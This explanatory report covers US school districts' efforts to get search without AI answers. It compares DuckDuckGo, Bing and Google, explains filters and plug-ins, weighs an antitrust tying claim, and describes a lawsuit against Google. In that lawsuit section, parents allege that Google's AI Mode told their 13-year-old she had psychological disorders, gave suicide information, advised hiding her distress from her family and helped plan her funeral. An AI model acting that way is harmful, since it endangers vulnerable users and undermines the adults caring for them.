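"AI-free" describes DuckDuckGo's search page, not the websites it links to. DuckDuckGo promises only to filter AI-generated content "as best we can," and recognizing an AI-written article is much harder than checking that a search page has no AI features. A student could click on a link and land on a chatbot-written essay about the moon. Google's plain links would have the same problem, so this is no reason to prefer Google.

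A bigger problem for administrators is that students can reach the ordinary DuckDuckGo, where the AI features are available, by deleting "noai." from the address. New York blocks ChatGPT and Claude in all its schools. If it adopted the no-AI page without blocking Duck.ai, it could give students access to the same kind of chatbot. The district's filter would have to allow one DuckDuckGo address and block the others, and someone would have to check that the permitted page still worked.

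DuckDuckGo designed all this for individual users. Its Chrome and Firefox extensions send searches from the address bar to the no-AI page. TechRepublic calls the extension a consumer product, not a tool for managing many devices. Schools can still make the page their default, as אדלסון reports, because administrators can set it through the browser's own management settings.

Schools with iPads may have more trouble avoiding DuckDuckGo's AI answers. In May, MacRumors reported that users of Apple devices could set DuckDuckGo as their default search engine but not its no-AI page. Unless that has changed, or a district finds another way to direct searches to that page, a student who searches from an iPad's address bar could still see Search Assist.

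DuckDuckGo has said that if it adds more AI products, people will still be able to search without them on its no-AI page. Districts want the same assurance from Google. But DuckDuckGo's assurance is only a statement on a help page, and the company could withdraw it as easily as Google changed its terms. Naveed Hasan's idea of a contract clause against unapproved changes would be useful here too, but a district that adopts a free search engine without a contract has nowhere to put the clause. New York might be safer if it insisted on a signed agreement.

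### Adult content and the school's view of searches

DuckDuckGo's adult-content filter is another weak point because users on the main site can change it from a menu under the search box or turn it off by adding "!safeoff" to a search. Many students would soon discover this. The company runs a second special address, safe.duckduckgo.com, where the filter is always on its strict setting, according to DuckDuckGo's *How To Use the Safe Search Setting To Adjust Adult Content*.

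A school would want both the strict filter and the no-AI page, but DuckDuckGo advertises them at two different addresses. DuckDuckGo says administrators can also force strict filtering by adding a short code to a page's address, which might let them combine the two. A district should test this on a student device, including with "!safeoff", before relying on it. DuckDuckGo also acknowledges that some unwanted content gets through even with the filter on.

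Lightspeed Systems, which makes the web filter on Los Angeles's Chromebooks, has argued that privacy-focused search engines don't belong on district devices. Its *From Safe Search to Safer Search* says that some, including DuckDuckGo, do not consistently enforce safe search or give schools enough control and visibility. It says schools need both in order to comply with the Children's Internet Protection Act, a federal law that requires many schools to block obscene and harmful images.

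Lightspeed sells filters and made this argument while promoting a new feature, so it had an interest in making other companies' safeguards look inadequate. The objection about safe search is still serious because DuckDuckGo lets users turn off its filter from the search box.

The objection about visibility seems weaker. DuckDuckGo's policy of not keeping search histories does not stop a school's own filter from recording the addresses students visit, which usually contain their search terms. Parents would disagree about whether this recording is reassuring.

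Los Angeles would have to resolve this with Lightspeed before switching to DuckDuckGo. The company may be more accommodating now that one of the country's largest districts is considering the switch.

### Bing's AI answers

Bing is better known than DuckDuckGo, and Microsoft is far better placed to support a school system with hundreds of thousands of students. But a district that simply made Bing the default would replace Google's AI summaries with Microsoft's.

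By default, Bing's results page shows responses from Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, whenever they are available, according to *Enable or Disable Copilot Response in Bing Search Results*, a tutorial on a Windows user forum. The tutorial explains how to turn the responses off in Bing's menu but notes that the setting is no longer available, so Microsoft, too, has removed an AI control that people were using.

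In June 2026, Jordi Ribas, who leads search at Microsoft, revealed a browser extension that removes Copilot answers from Bing and leaves the traditional results, according to *Microsoft finally realizes not everyone wants Copilot AI in Bing Search* (Okemwa, 2026). The article quotes Microsoft's reasoning: "Not everyone wants AI for everything." Google has taken the opposite position with schools on AI in Search.

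Microsoft offered the extension to individual users. Administrators can generally install extensions on the Chromebooks they manage and stop students from removing them, so a school might be able to require it for every student if it works in Chrome on those devices. A student who opened Bing in a browser without the extension would still see Copilot, whereas DuckDuckGo's no-AI page has no AI answers in any browser.

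Microsoft used to offer a version of Bing for schools. An administrator could turn on "School search" for a whole organization, and students and teachers would then see their classes and assignments in the results, according to Microsoft's *Select a school or work search experience*. The setting was part of Microsoft Search in Bing, which Microsoft retired in March 2025 along with the Chrome extension that made Bing the default search engine. Users can still choose Bing in Chrome's settings. Microsoft was therefore pulling back from school search a year and a half before Google's terms gave districts a reason to want it.

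That may help explain why Microsoft appears to have said nothing publicly about the dispute. It has made schools no offer like Weinberg's. Making one would also be awkward, because Microsoft sells AI to schools and would be inviting them to switch search engines to avoid AI.

In September, Microsoft and the American Federation of Teachers, the country's second-largest teachers' union, agreed on privacy and safety standards for Microsoft's AI in schools. Microsoft will not use student data to train AI, with a narrow exception for data that could help protect students, and it says the data it collects cannot be sold or used for advertising or product development. The agreement also bans AI companions. The union told Gecker (2026), in *Microsoft commits to sweeping AI privacy rules for students*, that the agreement is legally binding and requires outside audits. Google had not said whether it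 would offer similar protections.

These commitments are stronger than those on a help page, but it is unclear whether they cover Bing. If a student on a Chromebook opened Bing without a Microsoft account, Microsoft might be unable to tell that the user was a student or which rules applied. A district should ask Microsoft about this case.

Even if the agreement covers Bing, it makes AI safer for students, but the districts have asked for search without AI. Josh Golin, executive director of Fairplay, a nonprofit that works on children's safety online, told Gecker that the agreement sidesteps whether AI products belong in classrooms at all. He worried that schools would take good privacy rules as a reason to use the tools.

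Clancy would probably agree. In *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into Its AI for Schools*, Keierleber reports that she became alarmed when her son, then in fourth grade, told her that AI-powered reading assessments were replacing physical books in his classroom. A parent with that complaint seems unlikely to accept a Copilot answer in place of one from Google.

Bing could meet the districts' condition only if Microsoft gave schools a dependable way to keep Copilot out, or if the extension turned out to be enough. Until then, a district that likes Bing's links can get many of them from DuckDuckGo without the AI.

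### How the three compare

Schools can choose Guided Learning over the ordinary AI answers in Search, according to a report by Al Landes quoted in *Google Ties Search in Schools to Gemini* (Tsai, 2026), but both versions include AI. Google's announcement did not make clear whether schools had this choice.

Google is strongest on filtering. Administrators can set its SafeSearch filter on the Chromebooks they manage and lock it on other computers by redirecting Google's addresses to a filtered version, according to Google's *Lock SafeSearch for accounts, devices & networks you manage*. Advertising is the hardest to compare, because companies may treat a student's school account differently from an adult's, and someone on a Chromebook might use Bing without a Microsoft account. Districts should therefore get the advertising terms in writing.

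| | Google Search, from early 2027 | Bing | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers | AI Overviews and AI Mode, with guided help for some homework | Copilot answers by default | Search Assist and Duck.ai on the main site; none on the no-AI page |
| Off switch | None that keeps Search available | An extension for individual users; a school-wide setting is unconfirmed | User settings, or the no-AI page, which schools can make the default |
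| Adult-content filtering | SafeSearch, which administrators can lock | SafeSearch; Microsoft has retired its separate School search setting | Always strict at a separate address; users can change it on the main site |
| Advertising | Unclear for student accounts | Unclear for students without a Microsoft account | Search ads, which DuckDuckGo says do not rely on tracking |
| Student data | No commitment to match Microsoft's agreement as of mid-September 2026 | The September agreement bars selling student data, but may not cover Bing | DuckDuckGo says it does not collect search histories |

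## The lawsuit by the parents of a 13-year-old girl

The districts' dispute with Google is mostly about who decides what students use. A family in Charlotte, North Carolina, says instead that the AI in Google Search, on a laptop their daughter had to use for school, caused a mental health crisis that nearly ended in her death. No court has ruled on whether that is true.

### Court, parties and filing date

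The parents sued Google LLC and its parent company, Alphabet, in the Superior Court of Santa Clara County, California, where Google has its headquarters. They appear as John and Jane Doe, and their daughter as Emma. The family's lawyers are from the EdTech Law Center, which sues education technology companies, and Qureshi Law of Los Angeles. The parents have not sued the school or its district, and neither seems to have commented publicly.

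Sources give different filing dates. The lawyers' case page, EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), gives November 4. The New York Times, quoted at length in Slashdot's *Parents Sue Google Over AI Safety Risks On School Chromebooks* (2026), says the parents filed on Monday, which was November 2. A summary of the complaint, Bot Mutiny's *Parents Sue Google Over Gemini on School Chromebook* (2026), gives the same date. The later date may come from the case's move to federal court in California that Wednesday, which Law360 reports in *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*. If the parents filed on November 2, they sued the day before Google announced its new terms for schools and were not reacting to them.

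Google or Alphabet presumably moved the case, since only a defendant can take a lawsuit from state to federal court. If there is a trial, a federal jury would normally have to be unanimous, while nine of twelve jurors can decide a civil case in a California state court. The parents could ask the judge to send the case back, and there had been no reports of a ruling by early December.

### What the parents allege

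According to the family, Emma was a happy seventh grader with excellent grades and no history of mental illness. One day AI Mode appeared when she ran an ordinary search on her school Chromebook. She began to use it heavily in December 2025, the month Google released its Gemini 3 Flash model. By March she was exchanging thousands of messages a month with it, late into the night and again as soon as she woke up.

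Her parents allege that the AI convinced her she had several serious psychological disorders. They say it gave her information when she asked about ways to end her life, advised her on hiding her distress from her family and helped her plan her funeral. She once asked it how to stop her "addiction" to chatting with AI.

On March 17, 2026, monitoring software used by the school flagged a document that Emma had started in February, titled "Funeral". The lawyers say the school had set up the software wrongly, so the alert went to a counselor who had left nine months earlier, and this former counselor warned the parents. Emma's mother, who was away from home, logged in to her daughter's school account and saw her writing a suicide note. Her father intervened. The parents took Emma for an emergency psychiatric evaluation, and she now sees a therapist every week. (In the United States, anyone in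 crisis can call or text 988.)

Other reports say only that the school warned the parents. The lawyers' version is more believable because it gives Google someone else to blame, which is inconvenient for the lawyers.

The parents say they learned only then that their daughter had access to Google's AI. They also allege that Google lets adults with personal accounts see complete transcripts of their AI conversations but withholds them from student accounts. If so, the school and the parents had no easy way to notice thousands of messages. The software caught a document, and it might have caught nothing if Emma had not written one.

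### AI Mode or the Gemini chatbot

Emma used AI Mode in Google Search, as the New York Times reports. Bot Mutiny incorrectly names the Gemini chatbot. Her school had blocked the Gemini app and ChatGPT but not Google's search engine, according to an Agence France-Presse report in BNN Bloomberg, *Google sued over suicide-related AI chats on school computer* (2026).

The name is confusing because AI Mode runs on a Gemini model, so the lawyers can call it a "Gemini chatbot" without meaning the Gemini app. Asking an AI Overview a follow-up question automatically opens AI Mode, so a student can get there from an ordinary results page, according to PBS's *Google's AI search features pose unacceptable risk to children, new report finds*.

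Emma's school had blocked the best-known chatbots but left Google Search on, much as New York and Los Angeles did at first under their moratoriums. If her parents are right, that left a chatbot available to a 13-year-old. The case would have little to do with the dispute over search if Emma had used the Gemini app, which schools could already block.

Search is on the list of tools Google said it would turn off by default, and AI Mode will go off with it. BNN Bloomberg's statement that the list did not include the AI features in Search is therefore misleading. Even so, under the new terms Emma's school would have had to give up Google Search to keep her away from AI Mode, unless it found its own way to block the feature.

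Whether the school could have blocked it last winter is in dispute. The parents allege that Google built AI Mode and AI Overviews into Search with no way to turn them off, and school administrators have made the same complaint to the New York Times. Yet New York City had disabled AI Mode on student Chromebooks by early November. If the Charlotte school could have done the same in December 2025, Google can argue that the school left the feature on. The parents' claim is much stronger if New York used a newer control or a workaround.

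### The eight claims

The parents make eight legal claims, three of which are forms of negligence. The table explains them under California law.

| Claim | In plain words | What the parents must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for a design defect | AI Mode was unsafe as designed, however careful Google was | The design harmed Emma, and AI Mode was less safe than an ordinary user would expect. Or they can prove the harm and leave Google to show that the design's benefits outweighed its risks |
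| Strict liability for failure to warn | Google gave no adequate warning of a danger that users would not recognize | Experts knew of the danger or could have known, and the lack of a warning contributed to the harm |
| Negligence (design, warnings and general conduct) | Google was careless | Google owed Emma a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable company would, and harmed her as a result |
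| Fraudulent concealment | Google hid the danger on purpose | Google knew an important fact, had a duty to reveal it and hid it in order to deceive, and the family came to harm by relying on what they had been told |
| Negligent infliction of emotional distress | Google's carelessness caused serious mental suffering | The same as for negligence, with distress too severe for an ordinary person to cope with |
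| Violation of the Companion Chatbot Law | Google ran a companion chatbot without the safeguards California requires | AI Mode counts as a companion chatbot, Google broke the rules for one, and Emma came to harm as a result |

Google could try to defeat the first two claims by arguing that North Carolina law should apply, since Emma lives there and was harmed there. North Carolina does not allow strict liability in product cases, so the parents would have to show that Google was careless, which is harder than showing that its product was unsafe. The parents can answer that Google is a California company and presumably made its decisions about AI Mode there.

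The fraudulent concealment claim depends on what Google's leaders knew. The parents allege that chief executive Sundar Pichai and co-founder Sergey Brin knew Gemini 3 Flash was dangerous and rushed it out to catch up with competitors. They cite poor safety scores from KORA, an independent research project, as evidence. Those scores may help show that the model was unsafe, but they don't show what executives knew in December unless Google had seen them, or similar results of its own, before the release. The parents will probably need internal emails or test reports, which they can demand if the claim survives Google's first attempts to have it dismissed.

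The Companion Chatbot Law took effect in January 2026, so it probably does not cover Emma's conversations in December. It defines a companion chatbot broadly as an AI that gives humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. Companies that run one must have a procedure to keep it from producing suicide and self-harm content, including referring users to crisis services. If they know a user is a minor, they must also regularly remind the user to take a break.

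Google will almost certainly say that AI Mode is a research tool, not a companion. The law exempts some chatbots with a purely practical purpose, and most people use a search engine to look things up. But the definition depends on what the AI can do, and a girl who sent it thousands of messages a month about her state of mind was plainly getting something other than search results. Google would also struggle to claim it didn't know she was a minor if she was signed in to a school-managed account. It is less certain that a California law protects a student in North Carolina.

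Neither the case page nor the press release gives a sum of money. Families who win such claims usually receive damages for treatment costs and suffering. A finding of fraud could add punitive damages, and the chatbot law also lets an injured person ask for a court order.

### Google's reply and its likely defenses

Google has not yet answered the allegations in detail. Its spokesperson, José Castañeda, told Agence France-Presse that the company was reviewing the claims and took them very seriously. *Штучний інтелект Google у американській школі спричинив кризу психічного здоров'я підлітка* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of Bloomberg's report, includes a fuller statement, in which Castañeda said Google had worked with medical professionals and researchers on features that help young people find support. He said that Search has for years displayed hotlines to people who may be in crisis,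 and that Google built the same protections into its AI features.

That could be true even if, as the parents complain, Google's products never alerted an adult. A hotline number on the screen helps only a child who is willing to call it. Andrew Liddell, one of the family's lawyers, told AFP that Emma "was able to keep going back over and over and over again," so whatever safeguards Google had were insufficient. The full chat records, which would show how often the AI directed her to help and what it wrote when she ignored the suggestion, are not public.

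Google's best defense may be to question whether AI Mode caused Emma's crisis. The parents point to the timing, since she was healthy before December and in crisis by March. But a child may also turn to a chatbot because she is already becoming depressed. The parents need only prove that AI Mode contributed substantially, and the chat records could support either side. If the early messages are about homework and the AI was the first to suggest a disorder, Google will have a difficult case.

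Google could also blame the school, which gave Emma the laptop and left Search on. By the lawyers' own account, the school's monitoring software was sending alerts to someone who no longer worked there. A jury might assign part of the fault to the school even though the parents have not sued it, which could reduce what Google pays. In a separate suit over student data, Google argued that it did not need parents' permission because schools had consented, according to MLex's *Google moves to dismiss edtech privacy suit for collecting K-12 students' data* (2025). That argument is weaker here because a school's consent to let Google handle student data does not cover letting an AI discuss suicide with a child.

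Two broader defenses concern speech. Federal law protects websites from most liability for what other people post, and Google could argue that AI Mode mainly summarizes other people's pages. But little of what Emma allegedly read about herself could have come from someone else's page. Google could also claim that the AI's answers are speech protected by the First Amendment, or that an answer is not a "product". A federal judge in Florida was not persuaded by similar arguments in May 2025, at an early stage of a mother's suit against Google and Character.AI, a chatbot company. K-12 Dive reports that the two companies agreed in January 2026 to settle several such suits, including one by a Colorado family whose 13-year-old daughter had died. Those settlements did not resolve the legal questions.

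The EdTech Law Center had already sued Google after a predator reached a ten-year-old through Discord, a messaging platform, on a school Chromebook. Nhando (2026), in *Meta Verdict Sharpens EdTech Litigation Against Google's Chromebooks*, notes that juries in two other cases had recently blamed harm on technology companies' design choices rather than on what users posted. Emma's lawyers have an easier argument than in the Discord case because Google's own software, not a third person, wrote the messages.

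A ruling in another case could also come first. Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026) reports that the father of a 36-year-old Florida man sued Google over his son's death in federal court in San Jose in March 2026. That suit concerns the Gemini chatbot and an adult, but it may raise many of the same questions about whether Google is responsible for what its AI writes.

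### What the case means for the districts

Liddell told AFP that schools should turn Search off until Google either removes AI Mode or ensures every student is safe when using AI. The first part will happen by default under Google's new terms. His advice is harder on schools than anything New York or Chicago has proposed, because those districts want to keep a search engine.

The case gives district officials a safety reason to refuse AI in search, separate from concerns about homework or who is in charge. It also raises a legal concern for districts. In December 2025, AI Mode appeared in Emma's search results though no one at home had asked for it. From early 2027, an administrator will have to turn Search on, knowing that AI comes with it and that a family has blamed that AI for a child's crisis. If another student is harmed, Google can point to the administrator's decision.

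The lawsuit is much less relevant to AI Overviews than to AI Mode, because Emma's parents describe months of conversation, while AI Overviews are summaries at the top of a results page. New York can cite the case as a reason to keep AI Mode off, but it needs other evidence against the summaries.

A second lawsuit is closer to what the districts want. On December 1, the EdTech Law Center and three other organizations filed a class action in federal court in Marshall, Texas, on behalf of American students and parents. The plaintiffs want the court to make Google disable the AI features in its education products, according to Tech Justice Law's *Class Action Lawsuit Demands Google End Compulsory AI Features in Education Setting* (2026). They come from eight states and are not asking for money, according to an Associated Press report published by News 12 Westchester. If they won an order that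 covered Search, schools might get the page of links that Google has refused them. A final ruling is unlikely before Google's terms take effect, so districts can't wait for one.

Switching search engines would have removed AI Mode from Emma's ordinary searches if her school had also blocked Google's search page, but it would not have removed every chatbot from her laptop. DuckDuckGo has Duck.ai, Bing has Copilot, and new chatbots appear faster than filter companies can list them. A school that switched would still need to block those tools and make sure its alerts reached a current employee.

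## Whether Google Search can be separated from its AI features

Google's Chris Phillips told the New York Times only that Search and AI are "deeply integrated." ABC News writes in one place that Google will not separate them for schools and in another that the company says it is not possible. The claim that separation is impossible is true of the AI that ranks links, but it is very hard to believe of the AI that writes answers, which is the part schools want to remove.

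### From a question to a results page

Suppose the seventh grader with the moon assignment types "why does the moon have phases" into Google. Google has already done much of the work. Its software continually visits, or "crawls", websites and stores what it finds in an index that covers a large part of the web. Judge Amit Mehta of the US District Court for the District of Columbia outlined this process in his ruling in *Helena World Chronicle, LLC et al. v. Google LLC et al*, a suit by two small newspaper publishers whose articles Google crawls.

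Google then works out what the student means. Its software corrects spelling mistakes and recognizes that a page about "lunar phases" is relevant. It picks candidate pages from the index and ranks them by how well they match the question and how reliable they seem. Much of this relies on machine learning, in which software finds patterns in large amounts of data instead of following rules that a person wrote. Google disclosed one such ranking system, RankBrain, in 2015 and added a language model called BERT in 2019. Neither writes anything for the student to read, so removing them would only make the links worse. The districts have not asked for them to be removed.

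Next, Google assembles the page. Depending on the question, it may add advertisements, a map, a list of related questions, a short extract copied from a website or an AI Overview. When Google's systems predict that a summary would help, a Gemini model writes a few sentences based on the question and material from relevant pages. For many other searches, such as the name of a particular website, Google usually shows no summary.

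AI Mode has its own tab. It breaks the question into several smaller searches, runs them at the same time and writes a longer answer from the results.

Phillips is right that Search and its AI features are deeply integrated, but the AI features depend on Search far more than Search depends on them. Both features need Google's index and ranking to find pages to summarize. Search could still return links without the AI answers, as it did for about 25 years before Google began offering AI summaries in 2023.

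### Google searches that already come without AI answers

When Google released AI Overviews to the American public in May 2024, it also introduced a "Web" view that shows only a list of links, without the AI Overview, maps, or other additions. Users can open this view from the same row of tabs as Images and News, or by adding the code "udm=14" to the address of a Google results page.

This is nearly what New York wants, except that a student can bring the AI Overview back by clicking the "All" tab. DuckDuckGo's no-AI page has a similar weakness.

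Google's plans for schools are better evidence that it could offer a proper setting for turning off AI answers. Its planned guided homework help would replace the usual AI answer with prompts when a signed-in student asks certain questions. If Google can replace the answer, it could presumably leave it out. That should be easier, because Google wouldn't first have to determine whether the student was asking about homework.

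Google could more reasonably argue that a school setting would take too much work to maintain. Someone at Google would have to keep it working through every redesign of the results page and decide what it covered. It would obviously remove AI Overviews, but it is less clear what it should do with a machine translation, or with a heading that an AI wrote to group ordinary links. Google would have to make more of these decisions as it added more AI-written text to Search, and it may not want to make them for one group of users. However, Google hasn't defended its policy to schools on the grounds of cost.

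### How districts remove the AI themselves

New York could disable AI Mode on its own but had to ask Google to remove AI Overviews, probably because of how the two features are built. AI Mode has its own address, so a school can block it like any other web page. An AI Overview is part of the results page, so a school that blocked that page would also lose the links.

If the city used one of Google's own controls, that control could be fairly new. In July, AllK12's *Google's AI Search Is a Minefield for Schools* (2026), a blog post about a Common Sense Media report, said schools could not disable the AI without disabling Google Search entirely.

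Los Angeles went further in mid-November and removed AI Overviews. The district told the Associated Press that it continually evaluates its digital safeguards, including third-party tools, and the ABC News report concludes that it probably used a third-party tool to do this. Merod also refers to a third-party app, but neither source names it. Some districts, including Fairfax County in Virginia, have reportedly developed their own plug-ins to remove the summaries, so a district with capable programmers may not need to buy anything.

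A plug-in of this kind would usually be a browser extension that the school installs on every Chromebook. The simplest design adds the code for the Web view to the search address before the page loads, so Google never sends a summary. Another design lets the ordinary page load and hides the AI Overview. Google still writes the summary and sends it to the laptop, but the student doesn't see it.

A browser extension can edit a Google results page more easily than a filter on the school's network can, because the page is encrypted until it reaches the browser. The filter can usually detect that a student is using Google, but it can't edit the page unless the school has set up its devices to allow decryption.

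| What the school does | AI Overviews | AI Mode | What could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks AI Mode's address | Still appear | Blocked | Google moves AI Mode or builds it into the results page |
| Sends searches to the Web view | Gone | Still available from a tab, unless the school also blocks it | A student returns to the "All" tab, unless the extension redirects that too |
| Hides the summary on the ordinary page | Hidden | Still available, unless the school also blocks it | Google changes the code of the page |
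| Turns off Google Search | Gone | Gone | Nothing, but students have no Google results |

Hiding the summary is the most likely of these methods to break. The extension has to recognize an AI Overview by some detail in the page's code, which Google may change in a routine redesign. The summaries would then return without warning, and parents might well notice before the district did.

The Web view is more reliable, but students would lose some features unrelated to generative AI, such as the calculator and maps. A school might accept that for second graders but not for a high school geography class.

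### Whether the blocks will work in 2027

If a district turns Search on in 2027, Google will send a results page that includes AI, but an extension should still be able to remove the AI. If the district leaves Search off, its extension will have no results page to change. Deidre Rubenstrunk, a Long Island technology director, fears that her district's tool will stop working. She has reason to worry, but nothing Google has announced would necessarily break it.

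The first few months could still be difficult. Google plans to expand guided homework help in Search over the winter, and an extension built to find today's AI Overviews might miss a box of coaching questions. A district should test its tool again after the expansion, using accounts from different grades. Districts without programmers will have to wait for a software company to fix whatever breaks.

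Google could also block these tools. It controls the results page, Chrome, the Chromebook's operating system and the store that distributes Chrome extensions, and it could forbid such changes in its terms for schools. Ad blocking offers a rough precedent. In 2024 and 2025 Google introduced new rules for Chrome extensions, citing security and privacy, and the original version of uBlock Origin, a popular ad blocker, stopped working in Chrome. Those rules still let extensions hide parts of a page, which is all many of the schools' tools would need to do.

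Google would look much worse for breaking a tool that keeps AI away from eight-year-olds than for breaking an ad blocker. It may therefore leave the districts' plug-ins alone while continuing to insist that Search is a single product. Los Angeles and Chicago could accept that for a while, but they would have no promise from Google that the plug-ins would keep working.

### Whether the policy is illegal tying

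Zephyr Teachout, a Fordham Law School professor and longtime campaigner against monopolies, told Gould that "what Google is doing is illegal under antitrust law" and that she expected investigations by the attorney general's office and others. She said it was "simply not credible" that Google could not provide search without AI Overviews. She is very probably right that Google has the technical ability to do so, but that does not settle whether it is breaking antitrust law.

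The obvious claim would be tying, which means supplying one product only to customers who also take another. Schools would argue that Google makes them accept unwanted AI features in order to use Search. They would generally have to prove that Search and the AI features are separate products, that Google has market power in search, that it forces schools to take both, and that the arrangement harms competition.

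Courts condemn some ties between products without looking closely at their effects, but a court might look more closely at Google's tying of AI features to Search. In the government's case against Microsoft in 2001, a federal appeals court required that closer look for software built into Windows, because combining programs can benefit users. A court that followed this approach would weigh the benefits Google claims for AI in Search, including Guided Learning, against the harm.

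#### Separate products

Courts decide whether two things are separate products by looking at what customers want, not at how closely they work together. Although surgeons and anesthesiologists work on the same patient at the same time, the Supreme Court in 1984 treated anesthesia and a hospital's other services as separate products, because patients and doctors distinguished between them and might want to choose the anesthesiologist themselves. A switch that turns off AI answers would therefore not be enough to make Search a separate product. Schools would have to show enough demand for Search without AI answers to make it efficient for Google to offer it.

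Mehta has already applied this test to AI Overviews in the newspapers' case. The US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that AI Overviews are an integrated feature of Search, in a decision PPC Land dates to March 20, 2026. Mehta found it hard to imagine people wanting one type of Google result separately from Google Search as a whole. He wrote that if AI Overviews were a separate product, every other type of result potentially was too.

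Schools could give a judge much more evidence than the publishers did that Search and AI Overviews are separate products. Press Gazette reports that the publishers first complained that Google tied search traffic to a supply of news articles, and only later tried to make the claim about AI Overviews. Mehta observed that they did little more than assert that the two products were separate. New York could present its moratorium and its requests to Google, and Los Angeles could present its block, as evidence that customers acting for more than a million students want Search without AI Overviews. Google would answer that schools are an unusual group and that hardly anyone wants AI Overviews by themselves. I expect another judge would take Mehta's reasoning seriously, though only a higher court's ruling would be binding.

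Schools might have an easier time arguing that AI Mode, rather than the summaries, is separate from Search. Mehta wrote that the Gemini chatbot "may very well be a separate product," because it does not appear on the results page and people use chatbots for some things they don't use search engines for. AI Mode is part of Search, but users can converse with it, and Emma's parents describe her using it much as other people use a chatbot. A stronger claim about AI Mode would be of limited use to New York, which is now trying to get rid of the summaries.

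#### Market power and coercion

Market power would be the easiest part to prove. Mehta ruled in August 2024, in the federal government's case, that Google had maintained an illegal monopoly in internet search (Fortune, 2025). Both sides have appealed and asked for a hearing as soon as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. Google might argue that schools are a different market because an administrator can change the search engine for every student at once.

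Google's condition also looks like coercion, since a school cannot turn on Search without its AI features. Google can reply that students don't have to read AI Overviews and that schools don't have to use Google. Each district that switched easily to DuckDuckGo would strengthen the second reply.

#### A product that costs nothing

Courts usually describe tying as selling one product on the condition that the buyer also purchases another, but schools don't pay for searches. In the newspapers' case, Mehta noted that no money changed hands and ruled that the publishers, who supplied articles and received visitors, were not buying two products.

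Schools are much more like ordinary customers, because they would take both Search and the AI from Google. They also have an agreement with the company that covers their accounts. Tying one product to another does not always involve a second purchase in the usual sense. The US District Court for the District of Columbia cited an earlier case in which a judge let a tying claim against Google proceed. The plaintiff alleged that Google used a bundle of "must-have" apps to make phone companies preload its keyboard, Gboard. A school that has to accept AI Mode to get Search is in a fairly similar position to those phone companies.

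#### Harm to competition

Harm to competition may be the hardest thing for New York and Los Angeles to prove. Tying usually harms competition by taking customers away from rival sellers of the second product. In the 1984 hospital case, the Supreme Court reasoned that if buyers would not have bought that product from anyone, no rival has lost a sale. Los Angeles has a moratorium on generative AI for all its students, so if Google makes the district accept AI Overviews, it has not taken a customer from Microsoft or OpenAI. The moratorium therefore weakens the district's antitrust case, even though it makes the district's objection clear.

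A district that wanted another company's AI would have a better claim. If it pays for an AI tutor and Google then puts its own free answers above every search, students may stop using the tutor and the district may stop paying for it. The tutor's maker would then have lost a customer and might have a case of its own.

Teachout's prediction of an investigation is therefore easier to accept than her verdict. An investigation could help schools even if it never led to a trial, because a state attorney general can demand internal documents, which might show whether Google's engineers ever thought a setting for schools was impossible to build.

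### The Chegg and Penske suits

Mehta dismissed two more suits over AI Overviews on September 30, five weeks before Google announced its terms for schools. One came from Chegg, an education technology company, and the other from Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone and Variety. Both companies argued that publishers had to let Google use their work in AI answers without payment or risk becoming less visible in search results, according to PYMNTS's *US Judge Dismisses Publisher Antitrust Cases Against Google Over AI Search* (2026).

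Mehta expressed some sympathy at a hearing in August, saying the situation "seems really unfair" (Montti, 2026, *Judge In Penske Vs Google Says AI Situation "Seems Really Unfair"*). But the publishers' case rested largely on a bargain in which they gave Google their articles and Google sent them readers. Mehta found that they had only expected Google to send readers, and wrote that "an expectation is not an agreement" (quoted in Bryant, 2026, *Penske Media Lawsuit Against Google for AI Search Summaries of Articles Dismissed*).

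The ruling also addressed whether AI Overviews are a separate product. Penske Media had accused Google of unlawful tying in a February brief, PPC Land reported. 久遠 (2026) reports in the Japanese article *グーグルのAI Overviews訴訟、米連邦地裁がCheggとPenske Mediaの請求を却下* that the tying and forced-exchange claims failed because Chegg and Penske had not adequately shown an agreement or separate products.

These rulings make a tying claim over AI Overviews harder, but they do not establish that Google cannot remove the summaries. Mehta dismissed all three suits before trial, based on the publishers' allegations, so no engineer had to testify about what turning off the summaries for schools would involve. He also said that antitrust law was no substitute for legislation on the economic effects of new technology, PYMNTS reports. Schools may find that advice useful, since a law requiring an AI-free option for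 children would mean they did not have to argue that Search and AI Overviews are separate products.

### Tracy Pizzo's theory about Google's motive

Tracy Pizzo worked at Google for more than a decade, much of it on education and ethical standards for AI, and left in 2022. The new policy baffled her, and she suspects the publishers' lawsuits are the reason for it. She told Carrillo that if Google gave schools a way to turn off the AI features, "that's evidence that they can be separated," which would undermine the company's win in court.

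The theory would explain why Google is refusing a modest request from some of its most loyal customers. It also fits the legal test better than Pizzo's wording suggests. A switch alone would prove little, but if thousands of schools used it, Google would have created a record of customers who want Search without AI answers. The next company to sue could use that record as evidence.

There are several reasons to doubt this motive. Pizzo left before Google offered AI summaries in Search, so she is inferring it from outside. A switch to turn off the AI would not have given Chegg and Penske the agreement their cases lacked. Google's Web view already lets anyone search without an AI Overview, and Google won anyway. The timing is also imperfect, because AllK12 was warning schools in July, more than two months before the September ruling, that they could not turn off the AI alone. But by July, Mehta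 had already ruled for Google in the newspapers' case, and the other suits were pending.

The antitrust experts Carrillo consulted were not entirely convinced by the theory, but they did not dismiss it. Google did not answer NPR's questions about a connection. The company may have simpler reasons for its policy, such as the cost of maintaining another version of Search or wanting students to grow up using its AI.

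If Pizzo is right, superintendents may achieve less by complaining than they hope, because Google would be protecting a legal position that affects its whole search business. Google might then tolerate a plug-in in Los Angeles much more readily than an official switch.

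## What a school district must do to change search engines

A district can make another search engine the default if it doesn't want its search rules to depend on a plug-in that Google could break. On school-managed Chromebooks, the change takes one setting. Most of the work is keeping students from seeing AI answers after the switch.

### Setting the default

An administrator opens the Admin console, the website where a school controls its Google accounts and Chromebooks, and selects "Omnibox search provider", named for Chrome's address bar, the omnibox. According to Google's *Set Chrome policies for users or browsers*, the administrator can lock the setting and enter the new engine's name and search address.

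The address has to include the placeholder {searchTerms}, which Chrome replaces with whatever the student types. For DuckDuckGo's page without AI, the address would be noai.duckduckgo.com/?q={searchTerms}. A seventh grader who typed "why does the moon have phases" into the address bar would then get a page of links, without installing anything. Another field controls where Chrome gets suggestions as the student types, and the administrator can set it to use the new engine too or turn suggestions off.

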